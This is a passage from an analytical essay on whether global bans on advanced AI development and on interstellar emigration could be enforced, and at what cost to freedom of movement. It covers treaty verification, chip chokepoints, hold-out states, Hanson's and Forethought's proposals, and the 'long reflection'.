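Carlsmith worries that the ban itself would concentrate power. An aviation regulator can judge whether an aeroplane is safe without building any, and is trusted with manufacturers' secrets. The United States and China have no comparable neutral body. Allowing a next step in AI would require someone to examine the leading country's secret methods, and the rival's officials might steal them. Governments might respond by merging all AI development into one project, or one country might use its military strength to decide for everyone.

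He does not think this settles the matter, since unrestricted AI development could also give a few companies or governments enormous power. He suggests spreading oversight over several independent bodies, requiring openness, and making powers expire. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that their agreement carries less risk of authoritarianism than letting a company build superintelligence, which might leave one to ten people in control. Their comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is close and someone could control it, but it is a weaker defence of an agreement that lasts for generations. The draft agreement has no expiry date and gives the other members no vote on amendments.

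### Weapons treaties without a world government

Existing treaties show that separate states can jointly ban or limit a technology. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty has 191 members, and inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any site in another member country at short notice, though Scher says nobody has yet used this right. Neither treaty needs a world police force or stops ordinary people from emigrating.

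These treaties have also failed at times. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of the nuclear treaty and built bombs, and North Korea withdrew from it. Carlsmith mentions the Soviet Union's huge secret biological weapons programme, which for years violated a treaty that had no effective inspections. The world survived these failures, but Scher and colleagues think it might not survive a single breach of the treaty they propose. Chemical weapons are also easier to give up than AI, because businesses can't profit from using them.

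The best reason to think an AI ban could stay narrow is that advanced chips are hard to make. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. It depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and two or three companies dominate the supply of the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors have less need to monitor millions of people if they can monitor a few dozen factories.

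This advantage may not last. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that the spread of chips, better algorithms and the release of dangerous models could each make later restraint difficult or impossible, and that governments may not notice when they pass the point of no return. If he is right, the amount of policing a ban requires depends heavily on when it starts. Governments that wait until many people own the necessary chips would have to choose between no ban and a very intrusive one.

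### The border or the global ban

| | One country bans and restricts exit | Worldwide ban with open borders |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | May have to stay | Free to go |
| Factory owner | Cannot freely move most of her wealth | Cannot freely move AI chips |
| Researcher | Cannot travel without permission | Can travel, but faces interviews and monitoring |
| Opponent of the ban | Cannot reach a country with different rules | Has no such country to go to |
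| Danger if one foreign project succeeds | The ban fails, however tight the border | The ban fails unless members stop the project in time |
| If the ban proves a mistake | Other countries show what it costs | Nobody can see what it costs |

For most people, the worldwide ban is much less intrusive than a closed border, as long as it works by controlling something scarce. A country of 10 million that closes its border restricts all 10 million. The worldwide ban would closely monitor perhaps 70,000 people across all countries. It would also protect against foreign projects, which a closed border cannot do.

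The choice between a worldwide ban and one country's exit restrictions is closer if that country restricts only its experts. It might stop a few hundred people from travelling, and its other residents could still move somewhere with different rules. For a ban on conduct at home, such as Germany's ban on producing embryonic stem cells, even restricting experts' travel would be excessive, and a worldwide ban would take away other countries' choices for little gain. A worldwide ban makes most sense when a single project anywhere could harm everyone.

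### When a few states refuse

A ban that covers nearly every country is more likely than one that covers all of them. Carlsmith uses invented numbers to show why many states might join willingly. In his example, the risk of extinction is 10% if neither of two rival countries rushes to build superintelligence, and 50% if one rushes alone. A government that accepted these numbers would expect breaking a mutual halt to raise its own people's risk of extinction by 40 percentage points, which may outweigh anything it could gain. But a government that doubts the danger sees mainly the profit, so the states that refuse to join are likely to be the ones least convinced of the danger.

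Under the draft agreement, members would not sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to such a state. They could then try sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on its AI facilities. They would have to stop once the danger was over, and could not annex the state or change its government. The state could keep its other laws, and its companies could still rent monitored computing power in member countries.

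If this pressure worked, the hold-out would not grow rich from advanced AI, and the nurse would have no special reason to move there. If it failed, the hold-out might grow rich, but a small country could admit only a small share of the world's nurses. The factory owner could send her money there, but she could not legally send her chips.

The researcher would be the hardest case. A hold-out with a few smuggled chips would need people like her more than a country with large data centres, because better algorithms could compensate for its lack of chips. Members could pay her to work on something else or offer her a visa and a good job in another member country. A 1992 American law that Scher and colleagues cite made up to 750 visas available to former Soviet scientists, many of whom might otherwise have looked for work in more dangerous places.

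If that were not enough, members could bar a short list of experts from traveling to the hold-outs but let them go anywhere else. This would resemble Taiwan's rule for trips to mainland China and would have the same weakness, because an expert could meet a recruiter in a third country or travel on to a hold-out from there. The ban would work only if the other members also checked the experts' onward travel, so even this narrow exit restriction would require many governments to share travel information.

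## Leaving Earth as a way out of restraint

Even if every government joined a ban, people could escape it if ships could take them to other stars. No such ship exists. Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, has travelled about one light-day since 1977 and would need some 75,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star. But some writers expect advanced AI to make such journeys possible, and they disagree about whether a united world would have to stop people from leaving.

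### Why a world government might ban departure

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, the economist Robin Hanson predicts that a world government would be strongly tempted to do so. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Human organisations have kept growing in size and scope, so a strong world government is likely within a few centuries.
2. It will manage problems that people do not trust competition to solve, such as overpopulation, rivalry between national economies and the drift of their descendants' values.
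3. Independent colonies could undo this work. They could multiply without limit, change their values and outcompete industries at home.
4. Distance makes colonies very hard to control.
5. A single group that escapes and keeps expanding can cancel out success everywhere else.
6. So the authorities will want to ban settlement beyond the distance they can manage.

Hanson offers this partly as material for stories. He also suggests that if aliens are behind any UFOs, they probably come from a civilisation that imposed such a ban, but his argument about humans doesn't depend on that.

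The first premise is a guess about politics. Organisations have grown, but the number of independent states has more than doubled since 1945. The third premise is doubtful for trade, since goods from another star would take decades to arrive. But a colony's descendants might one day return in large numbers.

The premise about distance is much firmer. If a colony 25 light years away breaks a rule, Earth learns of it 25 years later, and a ship travelling at half the speed of light needs another 50 years to get there. The fifth premise makes even rare failures matter. Suppose each colony has a one-in-10,000 chance per century of producing a group that escapes all control. The chance that at least one colony does so is 0.1% per century with 10 colonies and over 99.99% with 100,000. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone similarly thinks that with so many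 independent settlements, one would almost inevitably cause a galaxy-wide catastrophe unless an extremely effective system of government prevented it.

A ban on departure would therefore have to be nearly perfect. More than 200 North Koreans reached South Korea in 2024, despite some of the strictest exit restrictions in the world. A starship would be easier to stop than a person on foot, at least at first. Accelerating a one-tonne probe to a tenth of the speed of light takes as much energy as the world's power stations produce in about a day and a half, even with no waste. Nobody could use that much energy in secret today, but a much richer society might not notice it.

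Staying at home is also dangerous, and Hanson thinks governments would ignore the danger. He expects humanity to meet an expanding alien civilisation in roughly a billion years. If humanity had never left home, it would be at a great disadvantage, much as foragers were when farmers arrived. A government could try to avoid both dangers by expanding first. In *Outrunning the law*, Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) argue that a group fleeing at a large fraction of the speed of light could escape its pursuers, but that a powerful group could prevent this by settling everywhere before anyone fled.

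### Sending the police along

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes letting people leave, but requiring every probe that leaves the solar system to carry a superintelligent AI as an enforcer. The AI is named after the "nightwatchman" state that Nozick defended. The idea comes from a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040.

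On arrival, the AI would keep enough power over the colony that nobody could overthrow it. It would watch large factories and any new AI systems, and would not let another probe leave without a copy of the AI on board. It would also accept changes to its rules from a legitimate authority, for instance after a vote or the discovery of a new danger.

The rules would prohibit a few very large harms. Colonists could not seize resources that belonged to others, burn up stars in a race to claim more, create suffering on an astronomical scale, or risk destroying the universe. An example of the last is setting off vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Forethought wants to prevent these harms because punishment would come too late. If one group conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might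 not find out for millions of years.

Colonists could govern themselves as they liked in everything else. The nurse could join a colony with free hospitals, and the factory owner could found one with hardly any taxes. But these few rules would still apply to them after they left Earth. Italy's ban on surrogacy also applies to its citizens abroad, although Italian police don't enforce it there.

The sketch does not include a right to leave a colony. A colony could stop its people from leaving, as East Germany did with the Berlin Wall, and the enforcer would apparently have no reason to intervene unless the suffering became astronomical. A society that had given up superintelligence could not use the scheme, because the enforcer is a superintelligence.

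Forethought admits that the enforcer could lock in a bad set of rules, and that a bug shared by every copy would endanger every colony. Using many different designs would reduce the risk of every colony failing together, but make it more likely that at least one fails. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. With one design, there is a 1% chance that every colony loses its protection. With 50 independent designs, that is practically impossible, but there is about a 40% chance that at least one is flawed. Fifty designs are therefore safer if a disaster would stay local, but one design is safer if a single colony could destroy the universe.

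Forethought would not trust any present government with such power. It would probably oppose the scheme unless engineers could guarantee that the enforcer would apply only the agreed rules, because an enforcer that travels with emigrants could otherwise rule them as a tyrant.

### The long reflection

Forethought also wants to delay departure until people have thought carefully about the rules. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill had earlier proposed a "long reflection". Once humanity has made its own extinction very unlikely, it would spend a long time working out what future it wants before doing anything irreversible. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes suggested lengths ranging from centuries to a million years. One reason to wait, as *For A Deep Reflection* points out, is that if people had settled the galaxy a few hundred years ago, they might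 have taken slavery with them.

People could still move between countries on Earth. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a critical essay, quotes MacAskill's view that fairly free migration would help, because where people choose to live is evidence of which societies are better. But he suggested that international rules might have to stop any one country from becoming populous enough to dominate the rest. The essay objects that the most attractive countries might then have to turn newcomers away, so migration would no longer provide that evidence. It also argues that emigration has historically limited how badly empires could treat their subjects, and it favors reflecting while settling space over reflecting beforehand.

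Hanson himself objects that ordinary life is full of irreversible change. Millions of small choices add up within decades to a change that is impractical to undo, as happened with the spread of the car. Preventing such change for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and would amount to a world government. People might also grow used to a static world. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

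In *Liberalism Forever*, a paper from August 2026, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein reach a similar worry through economics. They note that an economy growing by 3% a year becomes more than 360 times as large in 200 years. A 200-year reflection could prepare for that change only by first blocking it, and they ask whether this would require bans on AI development and space settlement. They would rather give out property rights in space in medium-sized pieces, even to whoever arrives first, and let trade move resources to the people who value them most. They cite Standard Oil as a precedent because it once dominated its industry and no longer does. But American courts could break up Standard Oil because it was within their reach, unlike a company that owned a distant star.

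Defenders reply that critics have taken the proposal too literally. Ord wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) that life and progress in most areas would continue, and that only bold and potentially irreversible steps would need to wait. *For A Deep Reflection* adds that AI might do more thinking in a few years than people could in 1,000 years. Goldstein and Salib are unsure what having AI do the thinking would achieve. If the AI reached conclusions that most people rejected, forcing people to follow them would be illiberal, and letting the AI argue its case might change little.

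The defenders' reply answers much of the objection about growth. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses. Energy use would take about 1,000 years to reach that limit if it grew by 3% a year, and about 320 years at 10%. A ban on leaving for other stars would therefore still allow a great deal of growth, if people could build on a huge scale around the Sun. But someone would still have to decide which other changes are irreversible, as Hanson points out. A launch to another star is the clearest case of an irreversible change, because nobody could catch a fast probe after it left. In its narrowest form, the long reflection would therefore mainly restrict leaving the solar system.

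### Deudney's case for staying closer to home

The political scientist Daniel Deudney would also limit building within the solar system. In *Dark Skies* (2020) he supports space science and the use of satellites to check whether countries keep their treaties. But he thinks humanity should not build colonies on Mars or the asteroids, or very large structures in space, for at least several centuries. He accepts that people must eventually leave Earth to survive.

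Milligan (2024), in *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*, picks out four of his worries. Weapons in space could make nuclear war on Earth more likely. Building and running large projects there could push the world towards a single authoritarian state. Anyone able to steer an asteroid away from Earth could also steer one towards it. A Mars colony might eventually fight a devastating war with Earth.

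Deudney also thinks that a world government with no human rivals elsewhere would have less reason to build up armed forces and become a tyranny. Once colonies existed, it would have rivals to fear. Caplan feared nearly the opposite, that a world government with no rivals could stay totalitarian forever. Both could be right, since rivals may make a free government harsher but also make a harsh one less likely to last.

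Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, agrees that a lawless expansion would be dangerous, but thinks humanity has to learn to govern itself on Earth anyway and could extend the same federal institutions to its colonies. Extending them to Mars is plausible, since a radio message takes at most about 22 minutes to arrive, while a letter between distant American states took weeks when the US Constitution was written. It is much less plausible for other stars, where a reply would take more than eight years. Milligan sees no compelling reason to expect space to be especially dystopian, and no obvious path into the future that carries less risk.

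People who leave Earth to be free may be disappointed. In *An essay on extraterrestrial liberty*, Charles Cockell argues that deadly surroundings will force settlers to accept far more safety rules than people need on Earth, and that their dependence on one another will make them easy to control. For example, a dissenter on Mars could not get away from whoever runs the air supply.

### How much depends on unknown technology

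| Claim | What supports it now | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Earth could not control distant colonies | No signal can outrun light | Whether people or machines can get there |
| A small group could settle a star system | Theory only | Whether machines can copy themselves and build an industry from raw rock |
| Colonists could hold off later arrivals | Theory only | What weapons and defences will exist |
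| One colony could destroy all the others | Speculative physics | Whether vacuum decay is possible, and how much energy it would take |
| An AI could enforce a few rules and nothing else | Mathematical proofs that some software works as intended | Whether such proofs could cover a superintelligence |

The argument for banning travel to other stars matters most when only a few large organisations can launch a probe and governments can still see them preparing. Nobody knows whether that period will last for centuries or a few years. A ban is unnecessary if such travel turns out to be impossible, and it may be impossible to enforce if travel turns out to be cheap.

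### Whether delay differs from prohibition

Humanity as a whole would lose very little by waiting. As the universe expands, galaxies move permanently out of reach, but Ord estimates the loss at only about one part in five billion a year, or about 0.0002% over 10,000 years.

A 200-year wait amounts to a ban for someone who wants to leave Earth now. In Oberman's example, Hasma's country delays her departure for two years, but she still has most of her life to spend abroad. A would-be settler who has to wait for the long reflection to end will die on Earth, and it may be little comfort that her descendants can go. An emergency could justify keeping her on Earth temporarily, but the danger from distant colonies has no obvious end.

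Delaying departure does have an advantage over allowing it, because a government can lift a ban in any year but cannot recall a probe after launch. That is a good reason to wait while people are unsure whether colonies would be dangerous.

Governments could also adopt a narrower restriction that bans launching self-copying machines but lets people leave. The right to leave belongs to people, and a factory owner who wants to launch such machines to claim a star is not exercising it. The ban would leave her free to move to Mars herself, but it would hold back a settler who needs the same machines to survive at another star.

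Whether a delay remains temporary depends a good deal on whether ending it or extending it requires two-thirds of the votes. If ending it does, just over a third of voters can make the delay permanent, as Hanson fears. Requiring two-thirds to extend it instead lets just over a third end the delay and allow a launch that nobody can undo.
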